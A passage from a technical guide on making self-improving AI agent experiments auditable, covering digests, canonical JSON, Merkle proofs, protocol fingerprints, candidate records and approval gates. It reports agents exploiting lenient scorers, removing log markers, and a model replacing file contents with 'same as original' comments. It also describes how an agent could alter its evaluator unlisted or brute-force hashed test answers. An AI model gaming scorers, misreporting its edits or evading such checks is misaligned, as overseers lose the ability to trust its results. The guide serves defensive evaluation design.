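3. Hash those bytes, and write the name of the hash function in front of the digest, as in "sha256:" followed by 64 characters.
4. Store the content under its digest, so that anyone who has the digest can fetch it.
5. Just before each run, recompute the digest of the copy in use and stop if it differs from the recorded one.

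Collecting the material for digests can't wait until the experiment is over. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models write test programs for agents' tasks and then use those tests to improve the agents. The team didn't save the exact prompts from the interactive sessions that produced the first tests, so nobody can compute their digests, though the team can describe what the prompts were for.

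The version-control program Git stores content under its digest. Its design document explains that Git names files, directories and revisions by hash, whereas older systems number them. If a disk error flips a bit, the content no longer matches its name. Editing a file creates a new version under a new name and leaves the old one in place.

### Canonical form and RFC 8785

Most manifests use JSON, a text format that allows many spellings of the same data. Two programs might write the same pair of settings in different orders:

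```
program A    {"trials": 3, "temperature": 1.0}
program B    {"temperature": 1.0, "trials": 3}
canonical    {"temperature":1,"trials":3}
```

The first two lines mean the same thing and are both 33 bytes long, but their SHA-256 digests have nothing in common. Someone who compared only the digests would conclude that the settings differed. The third line has 28 bytes, and both programs arrive at it if they follow RFC 8785, the specification by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. Its main rules are these:

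- Leave out all spaces and line breaks between elements.
- Sort the property names, including those inside nested objects.
- Write numbers as JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30.
- Write characters as themselves, except for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters.
- Encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

A list keeps its order because the order may carry meaning. The invented team should therefore sort its 50 task IDs before hashing them, but keep its trials in their shuffled order.

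RFC 8785 treats every number as a double-precision value, which can't represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,992. A program that reads the seed 9,007,199,254,740,993 will round it down by one, so two experiments with different seeds would get the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues require such numbers to be written as strings. But some software converts strings while reading them. In an example from the specification, a parser turns the time "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" into a date and writes it back with ".000" before the Z, which changes the digest. The scheme also leaves accented letters unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent look identical but have different digests.

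Several open-source libraries implement RFC 8785, although it is an informational document, not an internet standard. A team that writes each record to a file once and never regenerates it can hash the file directly, without needing canonical form. Canonical form becomes necessary when a second program rebuilds the record from a database or a parsed copy. It also lets a record carry its own signature, as long as the signer excludes the signature field when signing and everyone who checks the record removes that field first.

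Unlike settings, test files and agents' outputs should be hashed without any changes. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, but with a line break after the word it begins with 5891b5b5. A line break can also determine whether a file passes a test. In one task that Li, Yuksel and colleagues used, the model-written evaluator ignored surrounding whitespace and accepted files that the benchmark's own checker rejected because of their final line breaks. Trimming line breaks before hashing would have given the correct and incorrect files the same digest.

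### Directories and Merkle trees

A fixture is usually a folder, which a program can hash by listing each file's relative path and the hash of its contents, sorting the list by path, and hashing the result. Each line should also record the item's type and whether it is executable, because a test script that has lost its execute permission will fail. The list should leave out modification times and owners, since these can change when somebody copies the folder.

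Empty directories need their own lines. Another task in *VeriEvolve* asks the agent to copy a directory structure and put a placeholder file in each empty directory. Git doesn't store empty directories, so if a team kept this fixture in Git, a fresh download would lack them and the task would be easier.

Folder digests also help avoid counting the same result twice. Li, Yuksel and colleagues saved 55 final folders from runs with Claude and found that their evaluators agreed with the benchmark's checker on 70.9% of them. When they counted each set of identical folders once, 44 remained and agreement was 88.6%. All 11 duplicates were correct work that an evaluator had wrongly rejected, so including them had made the evaluators look worse than they were.

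The same method extends from one folder to the whole set of 50 fixtures. The simplest version hashes a flat list of the 50 digests. A Merkle tree instead hashes the 50 digests in pairs to get 25, then pairs those, and so on through 13, 7, 4 and 2 until one digest, the root, is left. When a round has an odd number of digests, the last one moves up unchanged. The plan record needs only the root and the number of fixtures.

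Suppose an auditor has the folder for task 1 and wants to know whether it belongs to the set. The team supplies six more digests, each the sibling that the auditor needs in the next round:

```
round 1    digest of task 2
round 2    combined digest of tasks 3-4
round 3    combined digest of tasks 5-8
round 4    combined digest of tasks 9-16
round 5    combined digest of tasks 17-32
round 6    combined digest of tasks 33-50
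```

The auditor hashes the folder, joins the result to the first sibling, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining sibling. After the sixth round the result should equal the root in the plan record. With a secure hash function, nobody can find siblings that make a different folder lead to the same root. Six siblings are enough for any of the 50 tasks. Task 50 needs only three (the digests for task 49, tasks 33-48 and tasks 1-32) because its digest moves up unpaired in several rounds. The program should put different markers in front of fixtures and pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a fixture.

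The six SHA-256 digests in a proof take 192 bytes, and the flat list takes 1,600. At this size the saving is trivial, so most teams should use the list. The tree is worth the trouble for large sets, since a million fixtures would need only 20 sibling digests per proof. Public logs of signed records use trees for this reason.

### Separate digests for separate questions

If the invented team hashed everything about each trial into one identifier, its 1,050 trials would have 1,050 different identifiers, and the team couldn't tell from them which trials tested the same candidate or used the same task. *Fugue*, an open-source program that runs controlled experiments on agents, keeps three kinds of identity separate.

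| Identity | What *Fugue* includes | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate behaviour | Harness, model and provider, prompt, skills, context, tool connections, agent configuration | Seven values: the parent and six candidates |
| Execution conditions | Runtime, sandbox software, number of parallel runs, tracing | One value for all trials |
| Comparison coordinates | Dataset, task, attempt | 150 values: 50 tasks with 3 trials each |

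To compare parent and candidate, the team selects two behaviours, checks that the execution conditions match, and lines up the trials by task. If it later reruns the fourth candidate on a new server, the candidate keeps its identity and only the execution fingerprint changes. (A fingerprint here is a digest of a list of settings.)

*Fugue* excludes names and labels from a candidate's identity. The example team can therefore rename its fourth candidate from "edit-4" to "run-tests-first" without creating a new candidate. Two candidates with the same prompt, tools and settings also get the same identity even if their names differ, which exposes accidental duplicates.

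What counts as part of the candidate depends on the experiment. *Fugue* includes the harness and model because people use it to compare them. The invented team holds both fixed, so the harness and model belong in its plan record. Execution conditions can also affect results, as Anthropic found with resource limits and Zhong and colleagues found with load tests. A fair comparison therefore needs matching execution fingerprints, unless the team wants to measure the effect of different conditions.

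### Protocol fingerprints and the field that nobody hashed

Liu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *TRIZᵃ*, base a rule for comparisons on a fingerprint of the evaluation protocol. In their system, a language model guided by TRIZ, a theory of invention, rewrites programs that detect network attacks. They fix the protocol before the search begins. The fingerprint is the SHA-256 digest of a canonical list of fields, including the dataset version and split, seeds, resource ceilings, stopping rule, and digests of the code and environment.

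Changing any of these fields creates a new protocol. If the researchers replaced one seed halfway through, earlier results would keep the old fingerprint and later ones would have a new one. The system pairs a candidate with its baseline only when their fingerprints match, so the researchers would have to rerun the baseline before they could report a gain under the new seed.

A digest of a dataset's list of fields can't show which field changed or whether the change matters. The licence is one of those fields, and a new licence changes the digest as completely as a new test split would. The team therefore has to keep the list next to its digest so that a reader can compare two lists line by line.

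The rule also covers only the fields that go into the hash. The full list of fields in the appendix of *TRIZᵃ* includes the environment digest, resource ceilings and stopping rule, but the list in its description of the experiments omits all three. If the experiments used the shorter list, a candidate and a baseline that ran with different library versions would still count as a pair. Liu and colleagues' controller checks code and resource records before it promotes a candidate, which would catch some of these cases. But one of their reported gains is only 0.15 percentage points, from 0.7470 to 0.7485, which an unnoticed library upgrade could plausibly produce.

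The invented example shows what happens in detail. Suppose the team's fingerprint covers everything in the plan record except the maximum memory. The original runs had a maximum of 12 GB. A month later an administrator lowers it to 4 GB to save money, and the team reruns the fourth candidate:

```
                        12 GB run    4 GB run
memory not hashed       P1           P1
memory hashed           P2           P3
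passes out of 150       87           76
```

The score fell from 87 to 76 because the winning edit makes the agent run the project's existing tests, and some of those tests crash at 4 GB. If the fingerprint leaves out memory, both runs have the fingerprint P1 and appear to be the same experiment. The team would then probably decide that the original 87 was luck, since 76 is almost the parent's score. Including memory gives the runs different fingerprints, P2 and P3, so the team would know to look for what changed before explaining the drop.

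The fingerprint should also cover the pass rule. In one campaign, a candidate raised Liu and colleagues' main accuracy measure by a relative 1.90%, but the frozen rule required 3.2277%, so the system did not promote the candidate. If the fingerprint did not cover the threshold, someone could lower it without changing the identifier.

To find missing fields, a team can change each setting, one at a time, and check that the digest changes. It should record default values too, because an unrecorded setting can change when the provider alters its default. Including too much is also a mistake, but usually a less serious one. If the digest includes the run's name or start time, no two runs ever match and the team notices within a day, whereas a missing field can go unnoticed for years.

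### Common faults and how they show

| Fault | What people notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The record names a tag or branch | Two people fetch the same name and get different files | Record the commit ID or image digest next to the name |
| Uncommitted files | A fresh copy of the recorded commit gives other scores or won't start | Refuse to run until someone commits or removes them |
| Converted line endings | Every text file has a different digest on Windows, though the text looks the same | Turn off the conversion |
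| Timestamps | Two archives of the same files never match | Hash the list of files, not the archive |
| Symbolic links | The folder's digest matches, but a file behind a link differs or is missing | Record where each link leads, and reject links that leave the folder |
| Downloads during a run | All digests match, yet scores move when an outside package changes | Download and hash beforehand, then run offline |
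| Digest checked only once | The archived copy passes the check and the working copy fails it | Check again before every run |

Some Git commands report only changes to files that Git already tracks, so they miss a new file that nobody has added, even if the harness loads it automatically.

A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another file. One hashing program may follow the link and hash the target, while another may hash only the text of the path. Hashing the path is easier to repeat on another machine, but the target can then change without changing the digest. *Fugue* does not package a candidate whose links lead outside the permitted folder.

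*Fugue* handles downloads by separating preparation from trials. During preparation, it fetches data, runtimes and task images and locks them by digest. It then writes a single lock file before the first trial, and if that fails, no trial runs. Trials cannot install, download or build anything. For SWE-bench tasks, *Fugue* also tests the official checker without a network, using controls like those of Zhong and colleagues. If the checker tries to fetch a package, *Fugue* rejects the task image, so the failure never counts against the agent.

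Live services cause a similar problem. Some of the evaluators in *VeriEvolve* queried GitHub while scoring, hit a short time limit and returned zeros that had nothing to do with the agents' work. Li, Yuksel and colleagues discarded those scores and switched to saved snapshots of the repositories, which a team can hash.

The same researchers also had a problem with a copy that changed after they had archived it. Their system compares the final folder of a weaker agent with that of a stronger one and turns the differences into new checks. On the directory-copying task, the weaker agent produced a correct folder, but file-synchronisation software later added a stray directory named "complex_structure 2" to the working copy. The system treated the stray directory as the agent's mistake, started another round and added a check against it to the evaluator.

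When the researchers went back to the archived folder, they found that it did not contain the stray directory and that all three versions of the evaluator accepted it, so they excluded the extra round from their results. They already had the archived folder's digest, and comparing the working copy with it before the round would have prevented the error. If an agent can write to a folder during a run, the team should check the files that should not change before and after the run, and keep them read-only where possible.

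### SHA-1 and SHA-256 in Git

A commit ID is also a digest, and in October 2026 it is still usually a SHA-1 digest. A June 2024 post on the Git mailing list gives reasons to move away from SHA-1, including NIST's deprecation of it in 2011 and later attacks such as SHAttered, in which researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

Git has supported SHA-256 since at least 2020, when GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.29* described it as experimental. Git's developers dropped that label in 2023, but ordinary versions of Git still don't use SHA-256 by default. According to *Fix doc default hash algorithm in WITH_BREAKING_CHANGES mode* (brian m. carlson, 2025), it is the default only in copies built with the changes planned for the next major version.

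That version is Git 3.0, and Git's list of breaking changes confirms that new repositories will use SHA-256. The list gives no date, but GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) reports that contributors have since agreed on spring 2027. GitLab has supported SHA-256 repositories for about a year. GitHub, whose lack of support was one of the main obstacles, has announced a private beta and expects general availability a few months later.

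A developer on the Git mailing list explains that the new default hash algorithm, SHA-256, applies only to repositories created after the change, and that cloning a repository keeps its existing algorithm. Manifests will therefore contain 40-character SHA-1 commit IDs for years, alongside 64-character SHA-256 ones.

The risk from SHA-1 collisions is small for most experiments. The known attacks require the attacker to prepare both files, and nobody has publicly shown how to match the SHA-1 digest of a file that someone else wrote. But a self-improving agent writes the files that people approve, so in principle it could prepare both versions. A simple precaution is to record the commit ID to find the code and a SHA-256 digest of the checked-out folder to identify it.

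Records should also contain the full digest. An eight-character hexadecimal prefix is convenient on a screen, but it has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary graphics card can try that many short inputs in seconds. *Fugue* shows a short prefix in the terminal and stores the full digest.

### Secret fixtures

Sometimes a team wants to fix its test answers in advance without showing them to anyone, especially the agent. Publishing a digest of each answer doesn't keep it secret if there are few enough possible answers to try them all. Nobody can reverse the hash function, but the agent can hash each possible answer and look for a match. If the answer is a whole number below one million, an agent with a command shell can do this in a few seconds at most.

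Hashing the answer together with the rest of the fixture doesn't hide the answer if the rest is public. The agent can fill in the known files, try each possible answer and compare the resulting digest with the published one. Merkle proofs can leak answers in the same way, because the first sibling in a proof is normally the digest of a neighbouring fixture.

The remedy is a commitment, which adds a random value before hashing:

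1. Generate a random value of 32 bytes for each fixture.
2. Put the random value in front of the answer and hash the two together.
3. Publish the digest in the plan record, and keep the random value and the answer secret.
4. After the experiment, reveal both, so that anyone can recompute the digest.

To test a guess, the agent would now also need the random value, which has 2^256 possibilities. The team also can't change the answer later, because it would have to find a different answer and a random value that together produce the same digest.

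Each fixture needs its own random value. If all 50 shared one, revealing it for a single disputed task would let people guess the other 49 answers. The value must also be long. A random four-digit number and a million possible answers give only 10 billion combinations, which a graphics card can work through in seconds. The team has to keep the values safe, because without them it cannot prove what it committed to.

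The secrets must stay out of both the agent's reach and the published manifest. *Fugue* keeps data containing answers in a file that only the owner's account on the host machine can read. It never places that file in a container where a task or agent runs, and it publishes only the resulting scores and the digest of the locked data.

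## Recording each change the system makes to itself

The harness should write a candidate record for every change the system proposes, even if it is never tested. The model that writes the change, called the proposer, may be the agent under test or a separate model.

### What a candidate record holds

For the fourth candidate in the invented example, record D5 might look like this:

```
plan             D1
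parent           digest of the parent's folder
difference       stored patch, by digest; 1 file changed, 2 lines added
result           digest of the candidate's folder
proposer         provider, dated model name, settings (inexact)
prompt           full text sent to the proposer, by digest
evidence         logs of 12 failed runs on practice tasks, by digest
reason           "Patches often break tests that the project already has."
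predicted gain   tasks whose projects include a test suite
predicted harm   time-outs where the test suite is slow
surface check    passed; only prompts/system.md changed
```

Anyone with the parent's folder can check the parent, difference and result entries against one another by applying the patch, hashing the result and comparing the hash with the recorded digest. The parent's digest is necessary because a patch's effect depends on the version it changes. For example, two lines that improve one version's prompt may contradict a line in another's.

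The harness has to identify each change by comparing the stored files, because the proposer's reply can be misleading. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, had several models rewrite a tool file containing a table of where to find 61 kinds of household object. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to return the whole file, it copied a few rows and replaced the rest with a comment such as "same as original" in 153 of 157 new files. The optimisation program saved each reply as the new version, which loaded normally but had an empty or unusable table. A person skimming the reply might think the table was unchanged, while a file comparison would show dozens of deleted rows. When another optimiser asked for patches, the same model damaged the table in only 3% to 4% of rewrites. The record should therefore include the format of the proposer's edit, such as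 a whole file or a patch.

The evidence entry lists what the proposer could read, so readers can check whether it had already seen the test tasks. The entry can also reveal when evidence isn't reaching the proposer. In Ganesan's system, each piece of advice in the playbook carries the IDs of the runs it is based on. Two of the programs that collect those runs searched only the top level of the run folders, so the first 16 problem runs never reached the system's memory. An empty list of evidence digests would have made the fault obvious. If another model summarises the logs for the proposer, the record needs both the logs and the summary, because an error in the summary can lead to a useless edit.

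The system's stated reason for a change may not be the real one, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any edit. But the reason is easy to record, and agents are sometimes frank about what they did. Ganesan describes four cases in which agents exploited a lenient scorer. In two of them, the agents described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores.

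### Comparing the difference with the mutable surface

An agent's list of the files it changed can be wrong without any intent to deceive. A code formatter may rewrite neighbouring files, a package installation may alter the lock file, or a test may leave output behind. An agent that did want to change its evaluator could simply leave that file off the list. Wang and colleagues' framework asks the editing agent for its changed paths, but then compares the folders itself. The procedure is short:

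1. Write the mutable surface into the plan record as a list of permitted paths.
2. List every file in the parent and in the candidate, with its digest, type and permissions.
3. Mark each file that the change added, removed or altered. A renamed file counts as one removal and one addition.
4. Reject the candidate if any marked path lies outside the surface, or if nothing changed.
5. Commit the checked files and test a fresh copy of that commit, so that nothing left over in the working folder can affect the score.

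For a bad proposal, the comparison might find this:

```
agent's list     prompts/system.md

actual changes   prompts/system.md      altered    permitted
                 tools/run_tests.py     added      permitted
                 evaluator/score.py     altered    outside the surface
```

If a proposal changes the evaluator, the harness should reject the whole proposal. If it instead restored the evaluator and tested the remaining changes, the tested version would differ from the one the agent proposed and would need its own record.

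A path check can't control what a permitted file does when it runs. In Zhang and colleagues' side experiment, the agent removed its log markers without needing access to the scorer. A new tool inside the surface could also write to the evaluator's folder during a trial, so the evaluator has to stay read-only or on another machine.

Some files also mix settings that the agent may change with settings that it may not. *Agentic Harness Engineering*, a 2026 experiment in automatic harness editing, uses a framework in which the agent registers new tools in a configuration file that also sets the model and its limits. The experiment's instructions forbid changes to the model and its limits, but a check of file names alone would miss them. The team has to compare such a file field by field or move the protected settings elsewhere.

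The surface may include parts of the improvement process. Wang and colleagues allow this because one of the methods they reproduce edits its own procedure. Their framework then loads the gate, the code that decides whether a candidate may become a parent, from the candidate. The candidate can therefore change the rule applied to its certified score, though not the score itself. A candidate record for such a system must identify which version of the gate ran.

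### Checking predictions in the next round

If a proposer predicts which tasks its edit will affect, the team can judge the edit by more than a total score. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built its loop around such predictions. One agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice, a second read the logs and reported why tasks failed, and a third edited the first agent's harness. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the starting harness had only one tool, a command shell.

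The editing agent makes one Git commit per edit and describes its edits in a JSON file called a change manifest. This is much narrower than an experiment manifest and corresponds to part of a candidate record. For each edit it contains:

- an ID, a description and the list of files
- a type, which is new, improvement or rollback
- the pattern of failures that the edit addresses
- the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break
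- the kind of component it changes, such as a prompt or a tool, and why the agent chose that kind

The Git commit records the parent commit and the exact diff. The change manifest has no fields for the proposer's model or the digests of its evidence, so a reader has to look for those among the run's other files.

In the next round, the program runs all 89 tasks with the edited harness and lists those whose results changed. It compares this list with the predictions for each edit, gives each edit a verdict, and rolls back the ones it rejects before the agent makes new edits.

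One weakness of the program is that it tests all of a round's edits together. In one round, the agent added a prompt rule against cleaning up files after a successful check and also made the shell tool block such deletions. It predicted that each edit would make the same four tasks pass. If those tasks pass, the comparison can't show which edit was responsible. The invented team avoids this problem by applying each edit separately to the same parent, which takes 150 trials per edit.

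Over ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score rose from 69.7% for the starting harness to 77.0% for the best version. Lin and colleagues also measured the predictions' precision (the share of predicted changes that happened) and recall (the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted).

| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
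| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted which tasks its own edits would fix about five times as well as chance, but two out of three predicted fixes did not happen. It predicted regressions, meaning tasks that stop passing, only about twice as well as chance. Of the 43 regressions it predicted, 5 happened, and another 40 happened that it had not predicted. Lin and colleagues call this regression blindness.

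Some of the regressions that the proposer failed to predict may be noise. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly ran unchanged agents on this benchmark, also with GPT-5.4, pairs of runs disagreed on 12.0% of tasks for one agent and 16.5% for the other, or 11 to 15 of the 89 tasks. If about half of the disagreements go each way, 5 to 7 tasks would seem to break between two runs without any edits. Lin and colleagues counted 45 regressions in nine rounds, an average of 5 per round. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues ran each task once per run and Lin and colleagues ran it twice. But it suggests that many of the unpredicted regressions had nothing to do with the edits, so no proposer could have predicted them.

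A team has to run all its regression tests, not just those for the tasks that the agent lists as risky. Task-level predictions also have a drawback, because the agent has to know the tasks to name them. In this experiment, the same 89 tasks guided the edits and produced the final score.

### A gate with fixed limits

Ganesan's system also requires predictions with each edit, but its gate applies fixed limits:

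| What the gate checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Location of the changes | Only the prompts, tools, advice and procedures that the agent may edit; every protected file must stay identical byte for byte |
| Size | At most 12 files |
| Score | No loss of more than 0.03, on either the tasks in use or the held-out tasks |
| Cost | At most 1.5 times that of the current version |
| Unusually large gain | Above 0.3, the change waits for human review |

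The gate checks files first because this takes almost no time, and a change that breaks the file rules never reaches the paid tests. However, the number of files is a crude measure of a change's size. The shell tool that Lin and colleagues' agent built up is 1,364 lines long, and an edit that replaced all of it would count as one file.

Only one playbook has gone through the gate, which rejected its four pieces of advice on cost. The playbook told agents, for example, not to repeat searches recorded in earlier notes, and to test a restricted search for 60 seconds before spending more on it. The advice was meant to avoid waste, but the agents ran more experiments. Grading the playbook took 57 minutes and cost $8.22.

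That advice came from a program that reviews old runs. The agent that is meant to propose edits has never had one graded. It didn't run in that session, and it proposed no change in an earlier trial. The case shows that the cost limit works, but there is no evidence yet on whether the gate accepts good edits or whether the predicted fixes happen. All of Ganesan's discoveries came from the system's original prompts and tools.

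Limits that compare a candidate only with the current version can also let small losses build up. Ten accepted changes that each lower the score by 0.03 would lower it by 0.3, and five that each raise the cost by 50% would make the system 7.6 times as expensive. To catch this, the team can follow the parent digests back to the original version and test the newest version against it too.

### Why rejected and failed attempts stay in the record

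Suppose that none of the invented team's six edits had any effect, so that every candidate had the parent's true pass rate of 50%. Their measured scores would still differ by chance, and the team would pick the highest. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, follows from the number of trials:

```
standard error of one candidate    sqrt(0.5 x 0.5 / 150)  =  4.1 points
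expected excess of the best of 6   1.27 x 4.1 points      =  5.2 points
```

The factor 1.27 is the average of the highest of six independent draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard errors. With 20 useless edits the expected excess would be 7.6 points, and with 100 it would be 10.2. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- All six candidates are equally good. If one really is better, luck explains less of its lead, so nobody should automatically subtract 5.2 points from a winner's score.
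- The trials are independent. A server fault that spoils 30 trials in a row would break this assumption.
- Every trial has a 50% chance of passing, which makes the standard error as large as it can be for these 50 tasks. If half the tasks had a 90% chance and half had a 10% chance, it would be 2.4 points and the expected excess 3.1.
- The score is a measure of performance on these tasks only. A claim about other tasks has further uncertainty from the choice of the 50.

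In the example, the fourth candidate beat the parent by 12 passes, or 8 points. If the edits did nothing, a single candidate would gain at least that much about 9% of the time, allowing for chance in the parent's score too. At least one of six would do so about 30% of the time. A reader who sees only the winning candidate would use the first figure and find the result much more convincing than it is. (A confidence interval for the gain is a separate calculation.)

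The same reasoning applies to Lin and colleagues' 7.3-point gain, from 124 to 137 passes in 178 trials. The standard error of each score is at most about 3.4 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would look up to 5.3 points better than it was. Luck probably accounts for some of the gain but is unlikely to account for all of it, since the chosen harness also beat the starting one in tests for which nobody picked the best of ten versions. It won by 2.3 to 10.1 points with three other models and with GPT-5.4 at two other effort settings. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the gain was only 0.4 points.

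To make such a correction, readers need to know how many candidates could have won. That number includes a candidate the team dropped after ten poor trials, because the team would have kept it if those trials had gone well, but not a proposal that crashed before its first trial. The record should therefore include how far each attempt got and why it stopped. Wang and colleagues' framework archives empty proposals, changes outside the surface and failed checks as separate types of attempt.

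Ganesan similarly accounts for all 104 recorded runs: 39 beat their parent, 58 matched it, 2 did worse and 5 produced no valid solution. Ganesan also reports 3 runs that crashes destroyed before scoring, which are missing from the system's own records. At least 10 of the 58 ties returned the parent essentially unchanged. When such a copy is exact, the parent and candidate have the same digest, so the harness can detect it before testing the candidate.

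Records of failed attempts also help the next proposer. Lin and colleagues' editing agent reads a history of earlier edits before making new ones, and it is instructed to try another kind of component if a problem persists after two rounds of fixes. If the history left out failures, the agent could propose the same useless edit repeatedly, and each repeat would give that edit another chance to be accepted by luck.

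### Tracing a fault through the lineage

A team may discover a fault long after it adopted the change that caused it. In the invented example, suppose the fourth candidate became the parent of later versions, and one of them, D11, added a tool for running tests. Months later somebody notices that the tool reports success whenever the test program crashes. The candidate records give this family tree:

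```
D5    fourth candidate, adopted
|-- D11    adds the faulty tool
|   |-- D13    rewrites part of the prompt
|   |   `-- D15    deletes the tool
|   `-- D14    makes the tool faster
`-- D12    adds a file search; its proposer read logs from D11
```

To find what the fault may have affected, the team works forward:

1. Find every candidate record whose change introduced the faulty file.
2. List the candidates that name one of those versions as a parent, then their children, and continue until no new ones appear.
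3. Add any candidate whose evidence came from runs of a version on the list, along with its descendants.
4. Test the listed versions again, or withdraw them.

The second step finds D13, D14 and D15. D15 no longer contains the tool but still belongs on the list, because the team chose its parent using scores that the tool may have distorted. The third step adds D12, which never contained the tool. D12's proposer read logs that showed crashed tests as successes, and may have designed the edit around them. A record with only parent digests would not show this connection. If a candidate combines the changes of two versions, its record must name both as parents, or the search will miss half of its ancestry.

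The search for versions affected by a contaminated fixture starts from the plan records, which list each fixture's digest. The team finds the plans that contain the contaminated fixture's digest, the results that cite those plans and the decisions that cite those results. The search then continues from the candidates that those decisions adopted, and from any candidates whose proposer saw logs of the contaminated task. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that contaminated benchmarks can influence later versions of a self-modifying agent, and that this influence often persists after further evolution on clean benchmarks. Replacing the fixture is therefore not enough to clear the versions that came after the contamination.

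One bad task can overturn a decision. If the fourth candidate passed all three trials of that task and the parent passed none, removing the task would cut the candidate's lead from 12 passes to 9, below the required 10. The team can work this out from the stored scores for each task. Wang and colleagues' framework allows a version to become a parent only if its evaluator, task set and runtime have the expected fingerprints. Under that rule, if the team replaced one fixture, it would have to retest the earlier versions before using any of them as parents.

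Once the team has found the source of a fault, it may want to undo that one change and keep everything built on it, but this is often difficult. For example, Lin and colleagues' agent added its guard against deleting finished work in one round, extended it in the next and tightened it two rounds later. Reverting the first commit would remove the code that the two later edits modify. Any such repair produces a combination of files that nobody has tested, so it needs a new candidate record and new trials.

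## Tying approvals to exact content

A self-improvement experiment needs two approvals. Before the tests, whoever controls the budget approves running the experiment. Afterwards, a reviewer approves adopting a candidate. The first approval should contain the plan record's digest, the mutable surface and the budget, so that it covers only that experiment. The second should contain the digests of the candidate and result records. In the invented example, the first approval contains D1 and the second contains D5 and D8.

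The agent hasn't written the six candidates yet, so there are no files to hash. The budget holder can therefore only approve a rule, such as "up to six candidates, each changing only permitted files, with 150 trials each". The team may then test any candidate that fits the rule. Adopting one is a separate decision that depends on the results.

*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes Praxa, a harness that moves a new version from candidate to qualified, then reviewed, then active, with a separate decision at each step. Each step records the exact source revision, the digest of the evidence and who decided. A benchmark score can help a candidate qualify but can't make it active. In one comparison, a candidate matched the baseline's perfect score over 180 trials and used 37% fewer tokens. It passed the benchmark gate, but its record still listed its serving authority as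 "none".

For a larger study that has not begun, Creadore plans two signed manifests. The first covers development, when nobody knows which candidate will win. The second names the winner once the development data is locked, and nobody may use it to fill in the first manifest retroactively.

### The fields of an approval

In the invented example, the two approvals might look like this:

| Field | Permission to run | Permission to adopt |
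|---|---|---|
| Approver | Budget holder, by name and public key | Reviewer, by name and public key |
| Role | May spend the team's money on tests | May change the version in use |
| Digests | D1 (plan) | D5 (candidate) and D8 (result) |
| Scope | Test up to six candidates that change only permitted files | Make the fourth candidate the new parent |
| Limit | 1,050 trials and $2,100 | One adoption |
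| Time | Monday, 09:00 | The next Monday, 14:00 |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | Two days later |
| Conditions | Pause at $1,000 if over 5% of trials have had infrastructure errors | Void if another record replaces D8 first |

The spending limit covers the plan's 1,050 trials at an invented price of $2 each, with nothing left for the retries that the plan allows after infrastructure errors. If every trial costs the full $2, the team needs a new approval for its first retry, so a sensible budget holder would set a somewhat higher limit.

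An approval can be genuine and still out of date by the time somebody acts on it. Koch therefore recommends a last check immediately before the action. For permission to run, the harness would do the following:

1. Hash the plan record and compare the digest with the one in the approval.
2. Confirm that the approver still has the stated role and that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
3. Compare the requested action with the scope, limit, expiry and conditions.
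4. Confirm that nobody has used the approval already.
5. Mark the approval as used and start the experiment.

These steps have to happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise two copies of the harness could both find the approval unused and start. Praxa uses a similar check, which covers identity, organisation, scope, consent, budget, freshness and the rules for that kind of action. A single failure blocks the action, and nothing in a prompt can override the check.

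If somebody adds one task after the budget holder has signed, the plan record has 51 tasks and a new digest, D16, so the harness stops at the first step. The limits would also catch this change, because 51 tasks make 1,071 trials and cost $2,142. But if somebody replaces a hard task with an easy one, the plan still has 1,050 trials and costs $2,100, so only the digest reveals the swap. In both cases the budget holder has to approve the new plan, and the team has to write new candidate records that cite it.

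### Fugue's preview and spending cap

*Fugue* uses a preview to implement permission to run. It divides an experiment into cells, each one attempt at one task by one version, so the invented experiment has 1,050 cells. The preview shows every cell, the expected number of model calls and the cost to reserve. It downloads nothing, calls no model and changes no stored state, so a person can see the whole experiment before spending any money.

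Any paid call, including a call to a judge model, then needs an approval that contains the preview's digest, a maximum number of cells and a spending cap. A research agent may propose the experiment and interpret its results, but it can't approve its own proposal or start a follow-up. A human operator's approvals go into a separate ledger, and only a private worker program can launch trials. After a crash, that program determines what happened to the trials it had already launched and does not relaunch them, so a restart can't pay for the same trials twice.

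The preview downloads nothing, so its digest can't cover the contents of files still on someone else's server. A team that copies this design should download and hash its materials first, so that the approver signs a plan containing the materials' digests.

*Fugue* also includes a tool for budgeting a series of experiments. In the documented example, the operator first runs 4 cells to measure costs and then asks to run 32, under a cumulative cap of $2,000. The tool estimates the cost of each unmeasured cell as the highest cost so far, adds 50% to the estimate for every planned cell, and rejects the batch if the total would exceed the cap. If the invented team's most expensive early trial cost $2, the tool would reserve $3,150 for 1,050 trials and reject the batch under a $2,100 cap.

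That caution is reasonable because agents' costs vary a lot. In Ganesan's project, one agent ran for 40 minutes and spent $7.15, pushing a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. The session budget could only prevent new agents from starting, so it couldn't stop one that was already running. Ganesan then added a cap for each agent, which the system checks before every model call.

*Fugue* requires a different approval for skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load. It fetches a skill from the internet for review without executing it. The operator then approves one exact digest and acknowledges specific risks, such as network access. If the publisher changes the skill, the old approval doesn't cover the new version.

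### The in-toto attestation format

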